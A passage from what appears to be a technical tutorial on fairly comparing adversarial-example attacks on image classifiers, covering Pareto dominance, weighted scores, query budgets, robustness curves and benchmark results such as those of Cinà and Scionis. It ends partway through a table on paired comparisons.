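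The averages cover only successful attacks. FGSM raised the error rate by 1.32 percentage points, so its averages describe about 1% of the images, while the local search's describe about 91%. If each failure counts as a confidence of zero, the average confidence over all images is about 0.01 for FGSM and 0.49 for the local search. On the second MNIST network, a VGG model with batch normalisation, FGSM found no adversarial examples, so it has no averages to compare.

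The measures also pull apart within the local search when the goal becomes stricter. These are the full results for pushing the correct class out of the top k guesses, on the CIFAR-10 network without batch normalisation:

| k | Top-k error rate | Confidence | Share of pixels changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.89% | 0.72 | 3.24% | 0.58 s |
| 2 | 80.81% | 0.89 | 6.27% | 1.51 s |
| 3 | 70.23% | 0.90 | 6.78% | 1.72 s |
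| 4 | 60.00% | 0.90 | 7.27% | 1.92 s |

Confidence, time and share of pixels rise together because the search has to continue after the predicted class has changed. Most of the rise comes between k = 1 and k = 2. The last row is best by confidence, and the first is best by every other column.

Researchers now regard FGSM as a weak baseline. Cinà and colleagues place it among the worst performers in their benchmark, and Scionis and colleagues leave it out of their pool of attacks. The local search beat FGSM in 2016, so that result is little evidence that it is strong by current standards.

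### When one method dominates another

The measures sometimes agree on which of two methods is better. When both attack the same model and images, one method dominates the other if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about these measures then has no reason to use the dominated method, however they weigh the measures. In the linear example, none of the three searches dominates another.

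*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) applies the same definition to individual perturbations, comparing them by distance and a confidence loss. A perturbation is Pareto optimal if no other perturbation dominates it. The loss is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and stays at zero once the model is wrong. The shortest step therefore dominates the sign step, because both have a loss of zero and the shortest step is closer to the original. If the loss kept falling as the wrong class's lead grew, neither would dominate the other.

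Adding a measure can end one method's dominance over another, but it can create dominance only by breaking an exact tie. If the shortest step uses DeepFool's formula, it takes as long as the sign step, changes as many pixels and finishes at less than half the distance. It therefore dominates the sign step on these three measures, but not if we add confidence. A paper can make its method appear to dominate a rival by leaving out the one measure on which the rival does better.

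The MNIST results in *ASP* (2018) include a clear case of dominance and a less clear one. FGM is a one-step gradient method like FGSM. The last row gives the total change as a share of the image's total pixel value.

| | FGM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92.4% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Share of pixels changed | 71.85% | 63.78% | 65.92% |
| Total change | 20.63% | 13.64% | 3.41% |

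BIM and DeepFool both dominate FGM. DeepFool doesn't dominate BIM, because BIM's success rate is 0.1 percentage points higher and the share of pixels it changes is about two percentage points lower. Most people would still choose DeepFool, because its total change is a quarter the size of BIM's. Dominance ignores the size of a difference, so a gap small enough to be due to chance can stop one method from dominating another.

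An attack that dominates on one data set also may not dominate on another. Sheatsley and colleagues built 576 attacks by recombining the parts of known ones and tested them on seven data sets, with and without adversarial training. They compared each attack with the best result any attack achieved at each budget, and in some comparisons the budget included computation. An attack's relative performance depended strongly on the data, how the model was trained and what counted toward the budget.

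Some searches return a set of undominated examples instead of just one. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) treats the number of changed pixels and the total change as separate objectives. It aims to cover the range between gradient methods, which change every pixel slightly, and earlier evolutionary methods, which change only a few. *Attention-Guided Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Large-Scale Multiobjective Evolutionary Optimization* (2021) uses three objectives, including the number of changed pixels and Euclidean distance.

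In the linear example we can calculate such a set exactly. If a search changes the heavy pixel and k − 1 others, the smallest distance at which the prediction can change is 2.4 / √(24 + k).

| Pixels changed | Smallest Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.30 |
| 76 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.22 |

None of these rows dominates another. Going from 76 pixels to 100 reduces the distance by only about 0.02, so an experimenter who cares about both measures might well stop before 100. But as *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) notes, knowing which options are undominated isn't enough to choose one of them.

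### Equal weights, three different winners

One possible way to choose among the three searches is to score each by adding four terms with equal weights: queries divided by some maximum, share of pixels changed, distance divided by some maximum, and one minus confidence. The search with the lowest total ranks first. For the single-pixel search we use its worst case of 200 queries, and we count a gradient as one query.

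| Queries divided by | Distance divided by | Sign step | Single-pixel search | Shortest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (most used) | 5 (largest possible) | **1.17** | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 (a round limit) | 5 (largest possible) | 1.16 | **0.79** | 1.54 |
| 200 (most used) | 0.5 (largest found) | 2.07 | 2.49 | **1.99** |

Each search ranks first under one of the three scalings, although the results and the weights stay the same. All three are easy to defend, and a reader who saw only one would have little reason to object. *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with the IMAP-IGS Preference-Guided Metaheuristic Framework* (2026) makes the general point that a weighted sum of quantities in different units is sensitive to the scaling, which is often arbitrary.

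The scaling determines how much each measure counts relative to the others. Dividing queries by 200 makes one query count as much as changing another 0.5% of the pixels, and dividing by 1,000 reduces this to 0.1%. An attacker who pays for every query should count queries more heavily than a developer who runs her own model. A score with a fixed scaling therefore suits some users better than others, even if equal weights make it look neutral.

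Published scores involve the same choice. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020) combines the model's accuracy under attack with the number of gradient evaluations, weighing one against the other with an explicit coefficient α. If α were 0.001, ten extra evaluations would have to lower accuracy by at least one percentage point to be worthwhile. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which tests attacks on tabular data, uses a logarithm to put four measures of how noticeable a change is on a common scale, then combines them in a weighted harmonic mean. It keeps success rate as a separate axis, so readers can see that FGSM, PGD and BIM often succeed by making larger changes, while DeepFool mostly succeeds with small ones.

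A weighted sum can also rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose two measures run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and three methods score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). No method dominates another. If the weights add up to 1, the third method always totals 0.6, while at least one of the others totals 0.5 or less. The third method therefore never wins, though it is the only one that would suit someone who needs both scores below 0.7. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that weighted sums tend to select extreme solutions when the undominated options form a curve of this shape. Scoring each method by its worst weighted measure would avoid the problem here, but this still requires weights and a common scale.

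Whether higher confidence is even better depends on the purpose of the search. The score above rewards high confidence, which suits an attacker who wants a safety margin. Someone trying to locate the decision boundary would expect a good search to end with a margin close to zero, so the score would penalise accurate results.

### Choosing the measure by purpose

It is usually better to compare methods on the one measure that suits the purpose and to set limits on the others. A limit such as "at most 20 queries" can be understood without deciding how many pixels should count the same as one query.

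| Purpose | Measure to compare | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Refute a robustness claim | Time to first counterexample | The distance and limit in the claim |
| Estimate how far robustness extends | Distance to the original | The number of queries |
| Test tolerance of faulty pixels | Number and share of pixels changed | The values a faulty pixel can take |
| Get wrong answers past a confidence threshold | Share of inputs with a wrong answer above it | The threshold and the largest allowed change |
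| Attack a remote model that limits queries | Queries to that model | The largest allowed change |
| Fool a model that the search can't query | Success rate on that model | The largest allowed change |

In the linear example, the best search depends on which of these purposes it serves, and we can choose it without weighting the measures. Only the shortest step refutes the claim that the model is robust up to a Euclidean distance of 0.3, because the other two results are farther away than that. If the claim extends to 0.5, all three refute it, and the sign step needs the least computation. If at most five pixels may change, only the single-pixel search qualifies. If the system ignores answers with confidence below 0.9, only the sign step qualifies.

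For the last purpose in the table, the comparison needs a limit on the size of the change. *CAAD 2018* (2018) notes that high-confidence attacks often have larger perturbations. Without a limit, the comparison may therefore favor the method that changes the image most.

The circumstances of an attack can also make a measure irrelevant. Wu and colleagues give the example of an attack on an automatic intrusion detection system. If security staff watch the system, the changes have to be small enough to escape notice, but if it runs unattended, the attacker can relax that limit. Wu and colleagues leave the number of queries out of the comparison when the target system doesn't restrict it. For attacks that start with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original, they compare only distance and queries, because the success rate is close to 100%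 from the start.

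## Comparing perturbation size under an equal query budget

An experimenter can estimate how far a model's robustness extends by giving every search the same number of queries and comparing the distances they reach. The comparison takes some care because searches use their queries in different ways and each returns thousands of distances, one per image. Cinà and colleagues built their benchmark to count queries uniformly and turn the distances into a single score.

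### The robustness curve and its area

Let ρ(ε) be the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly when a search may change them by up to ε. The curve starts at ρ(0), the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and falls as ε grows. On the same model, a stronger search gives a lower curve. One run of a minimum-norm search gives the whole curve, because each image counts as correct until ε reaches the distance found for it. Images that the model already misclassifies have distance zero.

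The area under the curve from 0 to some size ε₀ has a simple meaning. Each image adds 1/N to the height of the curve until ε reaches its distance d, so

area = average of min(d, ε₀) over all N images

The area is therefore an average distance, counting failed searches and any distance above ε₀ as ε₀.

Take the two searches compared earlier by mean and median, which attacked the same five images:

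| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Area up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.56 |
| Search B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Better of the two | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

B had the smaller mean distance, but A has the smaller area, because its distance of 3.2 counts only as 1.0.

### How the benchmark counts queries

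Cinà and colleagues enforce the budget by wrapping the model, without changing the code of any search. The wrapper allows 2,000 forward and backward passes in total for each image, enough for 1,000 steps with one pass of each kind. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero for every further query, so the search can finish without crashing but makes no more progress on that image.

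The wrapper also keeps the closest adversarial example found at any point in the run. Many programs return the last one, which may be farther away. Keeping the closest one is fair to the algorithms, but someone who runs one of these programs without the wrapper may get worse results than those in the benchmark.

Fixed-budget methods need a perturbation size in advance, so the benchmark runs each of them at ten sizes. For Euclidean distance, it starts at ε = 1, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once the attack has failed at one size and succeeded at another, the benchmark uses binary search between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes. One version of PGD, for example, used 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes, or about 100 steps per size.

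### The optimality score

For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any method in their pool found. These distances give the curve of an imaginary best attack. They set ε₀ to the size at which this curve reaches zero, which is the best distance for the hardest image. If A is the area for the method being scored and A* the area for the best attack, the method's score on that model is

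(ρ(0) · ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A*)

(The printed formula has ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ(0), but the text describes this factor as the accuracy on unaltered images, and Scionis and colleagues write it as ρ(0).) A method that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best attack scores 1, or 100%. The overall score averages these scores over several models.

In the example, ρ(0) and ε₀ are both 1. Search B scores (1 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.45, and search A scores (1 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 1. A gets the full score although its distance for image 5 is more than three times B's. Image 5 sets ε₀, so a search's result for that image can't change the score. A score of 100% therefore doesn't quite guarantee the smallest known distance for every image, although Cinà and colleagues say it does.

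### σ-zero, VFGA and the other leaders

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations on the full CIFAR-10 test set with five models, and 35 on 5,000 ImageNet images with four models. They report 815 experiments in total, but these figures give 650 (102 × 5 + 35 × 4).

The highest average scores on CIFAR-10 were 98.4 for number of changed values (σ-zero), 93.2 for L1 distance (PDPGD), 92.9 for Euclidean distance (DDN) and 97.6 for L∞ distance (a version of APGD that tries several target classes). APGD is a fixed-budget method, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size. No method reached 100, so each missed some closer example that another method found.

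Nearly all the leading methods rescale the gradient or keep only its direction, so its size doesn't determine the step length. None of the first-ranked methods uses a fixed step size.

VFGA, the fast method that stops early, averaged 80.2 on CIFAR-10, but its score varied widely between models. It scored 66.9 on an ordinary network and 94.3 on one trained to allow proofs of robustness. On a third network, both VFGA and σ-zero fooled the model on every image. VFGA scored 74.2 and took 3.1 seconds and about 142 passes per image, while σ-zero scored 99.2 and took 38.5 seconds and 1,998 passes. VFGA is the better choice here for someone who only needs a counterexample of any size. It is a riskier choice on ImageNet, where its success rate falls from 94.4% to 63.6%.

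Some methods thus use far fewer than the 2,000 passes allowed. Within that limit, a user could run VFGA several times or try another method on the inputs where it failed, but the score doesn't account for the passes VFGA left unused.

### The same method from different libraries

Most researchers take rival methods from public code libraries, and the choice of library can matter more than the choice of method. The table shows three methods on the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network. AdvLib, Foolbox and ART are libraries, and "original" means the code released by the method's inventors.

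| Method | Code | Success rate | Score | Forward + backward passes | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1 | Original | 100% | 96 | 958 + 938 | 523 s |
| | AdvLib | 100% | 93 | 1,000 + 990 | 275 s |
| | ART | 100% | 12 | 1,044 + 457 | 457 s |
| PGD, L∞ | AdvLib | 100% | 96.9 | 1,000 + 990 | 261 s |
| | Foolbox | 100% | 95.4 | 1,000 + 990 | 727 s |
| | ART | 100% | 77.4 | 1,010 + 980 | 799 s |
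| DeepFool, L2 | Original | 96.3% | 67.2 | 4 + 24 | 33 s |
| | Foolbox | 100% | 67.2 | 81 + 80 | 21 s |
| | ART | 78.1% | 47.9 | 334 + 1,666 | 297 s |

Over all five CIFAR-10 models, APGD's score for L1 distance falls from 90.9 with the original code to about 26 with ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the drop to one default setting, the number of random points from which the search starts at each perturbation size. ART uses five and the original code uses one, so ART's version uses up its passes before it reaches small sizes. It still succeeds on every image in the table, so a paper that reported only the success rate at an unlimited size would miss the problem. A paper that used ART's version as its APGD baseline could easily beat it.

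Default settings can also favour the newer implementation. On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9 for Euclidean distance, while the original version scored 36.2. The two versions use different loss functions by default.

In the benchmark's summary, BIM took 692 seconds and PGD 282, although both make about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes and differ mainly in PGD's random starting point. These times come from different networks, but the gap remains on the ordinary network alone, where BIM took 692 seconds and PGD 261. This BIM implementation comes from Foolbox and this PGD implementation from AdvLib. Foolbox's own PGD took 727 seconds, so the difference comes from the code.

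The likely reason is that only AdvLib allows a separate size limit for each image in a batch. The search over sizes soon needs different limits for different images, which makes batching difficult in the other libraries. When Cinà and colleagues ran BIM and PGD one image at a time, BIM took 10.2 seconds and PGD took 10.0.

They also found programming errors. One program crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified after the first step, and another fails if a label equals the number of classes.

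Some of the benchmark's detailed results look wrong. The TorchAttacks library's version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass on the ordinary network, so it can only have tested the original image. Its 5.2% success rate presumably consists of images that the network already misclassified. By the formula it should score 0, but the table for Euclidean distance gives it 66.2, well above FGSM, which scored 45.5 with a success rate of 98.6%. Several other programs with very low success rates also have high scores, which suggests that failures weren't always counted as intended. Such an error should hardly affect methods that succeed on nearly every image, but VFGA's score of 71.2 on ImageNet may be too high.

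### How the pool affects the score

Suppose we add a sixth image, for which both searches find an adversarial example at distance 5. The searches tie on this image, but it raises ε₀ from 1 to 5, which increases the penalty for A's poor result on image 5. A now scores 0.90 and B 0.95, so B ranks first.

Suppose a third search is added that fails on the first five images and finds an adversarial example for the sixth at distance 1. This brings ε₀ back down to 1. A scores 1 again and B scores 0.45, which reverses their order although neither has found anything new.

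With 10,000 images, a single new result should usually have a smaller effect, but ε₀ still depends only on the hardest image. An easy way to check how much this matters would be to recalculate the scores with a lower cut-off, such as the size at which the best curve reaches 1%.

Scores also depend on the size of the pool, which contains 42 implementations for Euclidean distance but only six for changed values. σ-zero is easily the strongest of the six, so most of the best known distances must be its own, and its score of 98.4 mainly means that the other five rarely beat it. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a combination of specialised searches broke many more images than σ-zero did. That test counted pixels instead of colour values, but it suggests that a larger pool would lower σ-zero's score.

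The whole pool may also have missed closer examples, since all its methods rely on gradients and may share the same blind spots.

The average depends on which models are tested. FAB, a minimum-norm method, scored between 86 and 97 for Euclidean distance on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks. It scored only 1.2 on the fifth, whose defence makes gradients misleading, although it fooled that model on 98.2% of the images. FAB's average is about 75 with this network and 94 without it, and neither describes such uneven results well.

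### Dividing one budget among several methods

If every method misses some counterexamples, it makes sense to combine them. The usual choice is AutoAttack, which runs four searches in sequence at a single perturbation size: two versions of APGD with different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if none of the four finds a counterexample.

The number of queries AutoAttack uses can't be set in advance. It depends on the model, because AutoAttack skips its remaining searches once one of them breaks an image. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, it averaged 192 queries per image on a model that got every attacked image wrong, and 7,006 on one that still classified 71.1% correctly. These figures imply roughly 9,800 queries for each image that AutoAttack failed to break, so those images accounted for most of its queries on the second model.

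Scionis and colleagues instead choose a total number of queries per image and divide it among minimum-norm methods. Their pool includes σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and a new version of APGD that adjusts the allowed size during the run. Methods can also restart from random points or aim at particular wrong classes. To find a good division, they first ran everything in the pool for up to 1,000 queries on 17 defended models and recorded the best distance after every ten. They then built the combination step by step:

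1. Start with no queries for any method.
2. For each method, consider raising its share to 100, 200 or any other multiple of 100 up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each option would raise the combined score, averaged over the 17 models, and divide by the number of extra queries.
4. Make the change with the largest gain per query.
5. Repeat until the total runs out or nothing helps.

Suppose 200 more queries for one method would raise the score from 0.90 to 0.92, and 1,000 more for another would raise it to 0.97. The first option gains 0.0001 per query and the second 0.00007, so the procedure selects the first. Choosing step by step may not produce the best division of the budget, but checking every division would take far too long.

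The split of queries among the methods is very uneven. When perturbation size is the number of changed values, σ-zero gets 3,200 of the 4,000 queries, most of them for restarts, while PDPGD gets 600 and FMN gets 200. An equal split would have wasted many queries on methods that stop improving early.

Scionis and colleagues then compared their combinations with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used to choose the combinations. The table gives the number of models on which each combination did at least as well as AutoAttack. They used the optimality score to compare results over the whole curve, and the model's remaining accuracy at AutoAttack's standard limit to compare them at the single size.

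| Distance | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Single size, 12,000 queries | Mean accuracy compared with AutoAttack, single size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The L2 result is the most convincing because the combination does better by either measure, mostly with only 4,000 queries. For L∞, the most studied distance, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the standard perturbation size. That comparison favors AutoAttack, which searches at exactly that size, while the combinations are meant to do well over the whole curve.

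The comparison over the whole curve also has weaknesses. AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes and drew straight lines between the results. Many of the differences in score are below one percentage point, and the straight lines could account for some of them. The best known distances also come from the same pool of methods as the combinations. If every method in the pool ran to its limit, the combinations would score 100% by definition, but AutoAttack might not.

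The combination also used more queries per image (12,000) than AutoAttack did on any of these models at its standard perturbation size. But AutoAttack has to run again for each additional size, so it would need more queries to draw a curve. The 12,000 queries don't include choosing the division, which took a full run of the pool on 17 models. Other users don't have to repeat that step, because the chosen combinations are public.

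### Ranking defences over all sizes

A robustness curve can also be used to compare models attacked by the same search. Scionis and colleagues evaluated 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet models. The ranking changed with the allowed perturbation size, both for Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10 and for L∞ distance on ImageNet, where all ten models moved by at least two places.

These shifts occur because the curves cross. One model may keep 60% accuracy at the standard perturbation size but lose nearly all of it at slightly larger sizes, while another is less accurate at the standard size but declines slowly. A ranking at one size therefore applies only to that size. If a safety requirement specifies a size, the relevant ranking is the one at that size, even if the order changes at larger sizes.

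To rank models without choosing a perturbation size, Scionis and colleagues calculate the area under each model's curve and divide it by the area for an imaginary best defence. For each image, this defence has the largest distance found on any of the models. The ranking still depends strongly on the distance measure. The model that came first of 20 for L∞ distance was 13th for the number of changed values, 14th for L1 and 16th for L2. A model trained to resist sparse changes came first for the number of changed values and 18th for each of the other three measures.

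The curves can also save queries. If a new model already looks worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, Scionis and colleagues recommend rejecting it without running the other 8,000. This is a sensible rule for a fixed test, because more queries can only lower the new model's curve. It doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better search might lower it further.

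### 576 methods built from parts

Sheatsley and colleagues used a similar score in 2022 to rank 576 recombined attacks, 568 of them new. The score was the area between an attack's curve and the best result in the pool.

Sheatsley and colleagues build their best curve from the lowest accuracy that any single method achieved at each size, while Cinà and colleagues take the best distance for each image. Suppose there are two images, and one search breaks the first at distance 0.2 and the second at 1.0, while another search does the reverse. Each search alone leaves 50% of the images correct at size 0.5, so the curve of Sheatsley and colleagues is at 50% there. The curve of Cinà and colleagues is at zero, because choosing the better search for each image breaks both. Their curve is the stricter standard, and it rewards methods that succeed where others fail.

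Sheatsley and colleagues also show why the area is more informative than the perturbation size needed to reach a target accuracy. On MNIST, they first ranked methods by the distance at which accuracy fell below 1%. DeepFool and FAB lowered accuracy almost immediately but never got it below 1%, so their distance counted as infinite and they ranked 136th and 137th of 192, even though their curves were clearly among the best.

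For some rankings, Sheatsley and colleagues added computing time to the distance:

total cost = distance + θ · time

The weight on time, θ, ranged from 0, which ignores time, to 2. Giving time any weight changed the ranking considerably when perturbation size was measured by the number of changed values, but hardly at all when it was measured by L∞ distance. As with any weighted sum, the meaning of θ depends on the units of the quantities being added.

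No method was best at every size. Rankings on CIFAR-10 differed greatly from those on the other six data sets, and adversarial training could change the order even more. For Euclidean distance on MNIST, the ten best methods on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. A method's rank on one kind of model is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

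Every method in these experiments had a budget of 1,000 iterations. This did not equalize the number of passes, because an iteration of DeepFool or JSMA takes more passes than one of PGD. Most methods converged in fewer than 100 iterations, so extra passes would probably not have changed the distances much.

### Searches without gradients

Neither Cinà and colleagues nor Scionis and colleagues include black-box methods. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) covers many of them, with 29 that query the model and 30 that rely on transfer from another model. Its 14,950 evaluations use CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet.

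A single score for all these methods would make little sense because they are designed for different goals. Methods that use only the predicted label usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original, so it is natural to compare their distance from the original after a given number of queries. Methods that use the model's probabilities start from the original and stop as soon as they find an adversarial example within a fixed perturbation size, so the natural comparison is how many queries they need. Transfer methods don't query the attacked model during the search, so a limit on queries to that model doesn't restrict them.

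Zheng and colleagues name CISA as the best method that uses only labels and MCG as the best that uses probabilities. MCG also uses a substitute model, and Zheng and colleagues find that methods that do so need fewer queries and smaller perturbations. They count only queries to the attacked model, so the count leaves out any work an attacker must do to obtain a substitute.

They also find that images far from the decision boundary take more queries for many kinds of search. A method tested mostly on images near the boundary will therefore look faster than it is, even if every method has the same query limit.

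### What equal passes leave out

Cinà and colleagues count a forward and a backward pass equally, which seems reasonable on their hardware, judging by their run times. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, DDN took 262 seconds for 1,000 passes of each kind, and FAB took 270 seconds for 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes. If the passes account for all of this time, a backward pass takes about 13% longer than a forward one. The ratio may be quite different on other systems, so it helps that the benchmark lists the two counts separately.

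Work outside the model causes larger differences in running time. For L∞ distance on the same network, ART's version of the Carlini-Wagner method took 2,270 seconds, about nine times as long as the 261 seconds AdvLib's PGD took, although each used nearly 2,000 passes.

Using default settings is well justified, since most users never change them and tuning 102 programs would take a great deal of work. But developers choose defaults for the conditions they expect. Most versions of the Carlini-Wagner method run for 10,000 steps by default and repeat this to find a good weight for the distance. Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole procedure into 2,000 passes, and a method designed for long runs may do worse under such a limit than one designed for short runs. Scores at several limits would show whether the ranking changes. Scionis and colleagues kept records after every ten queries, so their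 data allow this comparison without rerunning anything.

The pass counts also don't measure the time to the first counterexample. σ-zero's 1,998 passes cover the whole run, and most of them may have gone into improving an adversarial example found early. VFGA stops soon after succeeding, so its count is much closer to the time to its first counterexample, and comparing the two counts exaggerates VFGA's speed advantage. The wrapper already checks each candidate, so it could easily record the number of passes at the first success.

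Confidence doesn't affect the score either. Two searches that return the same distances get the same score even if one produces much more confident errors. The wrapper keeps the closest example, which tends to be one that the model only just misclassifies. APGD is designed to push the loss as high as possible within a fixed perturbation size, but the benchmark ranks it by the smallest size at which it succeeds.

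## Designing and reading a fair comparison

The purpose of a comparison should be settled first, because it determines which measure to compare and which conditions to hold fixed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) contrasts a study of whether an outsider can fool a particular spam filter with a study of the worst case for a self-driving car's vision system. The outsider can't compute gradients and may have few queries, while the second study should use everything the experimenter knows about the model. The paper advises people who test defences and want the strongest possible search, almost regardless of the time and computation it takes. Someone who compares searches also needs to know how much time and computation each one takes, so some of the advice needs adapting.

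### Conditions that all the methods share

The next step is to fix the models, the original images, the access to the model and the allowed changes. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state such conditions because without them a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Similarly, an experimenter who can choose the images or the distance limit after seeing the results can often find a choice that supports the claim that one search beats another.

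Every method should attack the same list of correctly classified images, drawn at random beforehand. The starting points should also be reported, because they can change the result. An example comes from fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer repeatedly alters another program's input files until that program crashes. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) ran two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast, on a program called nm. With an empty starting file, AFLFast found a median of 1,239 crashing inputs and AFL found 448. With a small valid file, the medians were 24 and 23. A search for adversarial examples that starts from an image of another class could be just as sensitive to the choice of that image.

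A fair comparison should include random search. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, describe an award-winning paper in which an evolutionary search repaired software bugs, using 40 candidates per generation. In half of the cases, the search needed at most 41 evaluations on average. It typically found the repair among its random starting candidates, before any evolution. The paper didn't compare the method with random search, which would probably have done about as well.

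### Equal tuning on separate images

According to Carlini and colleagues, settings such as the step size can change a search's success rate by an order of magnitude, and default settings may fail on a new defence. Cinà and colleagues kept the defaults in their benchmark. A comparison of the methods themselves, however, should give each one the same tuning effort, such as 20 settings on the same 100 images. If a researcher tries 20 settings for her own method and only one for the other, she can't tell how much of the difference comes from the tuning.

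A fair final test uses none of the tuning images, because reusing them would favour the method with more settings to choose from. Suppose that 20 settings of one method all have a true success rate of 75%. On 200 images, each measured rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would reach about 81% by luck alone. In practice the gain would be smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same images, but it would remain until the chosen setting was tested on new ones.

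Giving every method the same number of tuning attempts can still favor methods that are easier to tune. Twenty attempts may be plenty for a method with one important setting and far too few for a method with ten. Ease of tuning is a real convenience, so it makes sense to report both the default and the tuned results.

### One log for several comparisons

During each run, the experimenter should record every adversarial example that no earlier one dominates on share of pixels, distance and confidence. An invented log for one image might look like this:

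| Queries | Seconds | Share of pixels changed | Euclidean distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.3 | 100% | 1.90 | 0.97 |
| 310 | 2.2 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 850 | 6.0 | 64% | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 2,600 | 18.2 | 70% | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The last example doesn't set a record on any measure, so a program that saved only record-setting examples would discard it. Yet it has the highest confidence of any example within a distance of 0.5.

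The log allows three different comparisons, each with something held fixed:

- To compare time, fix the maximum distance. With a limit of 0.5, this search took 850 queries or 6.0 seconds. With a limit of 2.0, it took 40 queries.
- To compare distance, fix the number of queries. After 1,000 queries, the closest example was at 0.47.
- To compare confidence, fix the model, the maximum distance and the number of queries. Within a distance of 0.5, the highest confidence was 0.52 after 1,000 queries and 0.80 after 3,000.

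The last comparison has to use the same model throughout because logit scales differ between models. The experimenter can treat the share of pixels changed like distance, either comparing it after a fixed number of queries or setting a limit on it.

A search's log contains only what it found while optimizing its own objective. A fair comparison of confidence should therefore rerun each method with settings that favor a large margin, where the method has such settings.

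### Rechecking every result with one program

After the runs, a single program should open each saved image, check that it is valid and within the allowed distance, pass it through the model, and recalculate all the measures. The searches' own code may check images before rounding, count colour values instead of pixels, or report a logit margin as "confidence", and any of these differences could decide a close comparison.

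Carlini and colleagues also suggest checks on the results as a whole. A larger distance limit should never lower the success rate, and a search with many steps should do better than one with a single step. With no distance limit, every search should succeed on every image. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, a search can make any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

Searches that use gradients should normally beat black-box searches, which don't, and checking this is most useful image by image. If a black-box search succeeds on many images where a gradient search fails, the model's gradients are probably misleading. The gradient search then needs adapting before anyone concludes that it is the weaker method.

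Carlini and colleagues' convergence test is also useful for comparing the distances that searches eventually reach. The experimenter doubles the number of iterations and checks whether the results improve. If they do, the reported distances partly reflect the budget. In a comparison at a fixed number of queries, improvement after doubling is a reason to show results at several budgets, not an error.

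### When the curves cross

Suppose that methods A and B attack the same 200 images, with a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5. These are the numbers of images on which each has succeeded by a given number of queries:

| Queries per image | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) |
| 1,000 | 150 (75%) | 160 (80%) |
| 10,000 | 156 (78%) | 184 (92%) |

A is clearly better for someone who can run only 100 queries, and B for someone who can run 10,000. A paper that reported either row alone would be accurate but would mislead readers with a different query limit. One run of 10,000 queries per image is enough to fill the whole table, because the log records which images each search had solved at the earlier points. Arcuri and Briand similarly suggest that searches with nearly equal success rates be compared again at half the time limit, using the same runs.

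Klees and colleagues found such a crossing when they ran the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast on nm, starting from three sampled files. After 6 hours, the median number of crashing inputs found was 4 for AFLFast and 0 for AFL. After 24 hours, it was 8 for AFLFast and 14 for AFL. Both differences were statistically significant. (The paper's introduction reverses the two names, but its detailed results and plot match the figures here.) Klees and colleagues recommend plotting performance over time and running fuzzers for at least 24 hours.

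The area under such a plot is a poor substitute for the plot. In an example from the same paper, a fuzzer that finds one crash per second for five seconds scores 12.5 crash-seconds, while one that finds all five in the last second scores 2.5. The area rewards early results, but it can also rank a fuzzer that finds 5 crashes at a steady rate above one that finds 10 late in the run.

Which part of the curve matters depends on access to the model. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. A's early lead therefore matters little for attackers with full access. It matters much more if each query goes to someone else's model, or if a developer has a million images to test.

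### Is B really better at 1,000 queries?

B leads by 5 percentage points at 1,000 queries. Since both methods attacked the same images, the results pair up:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
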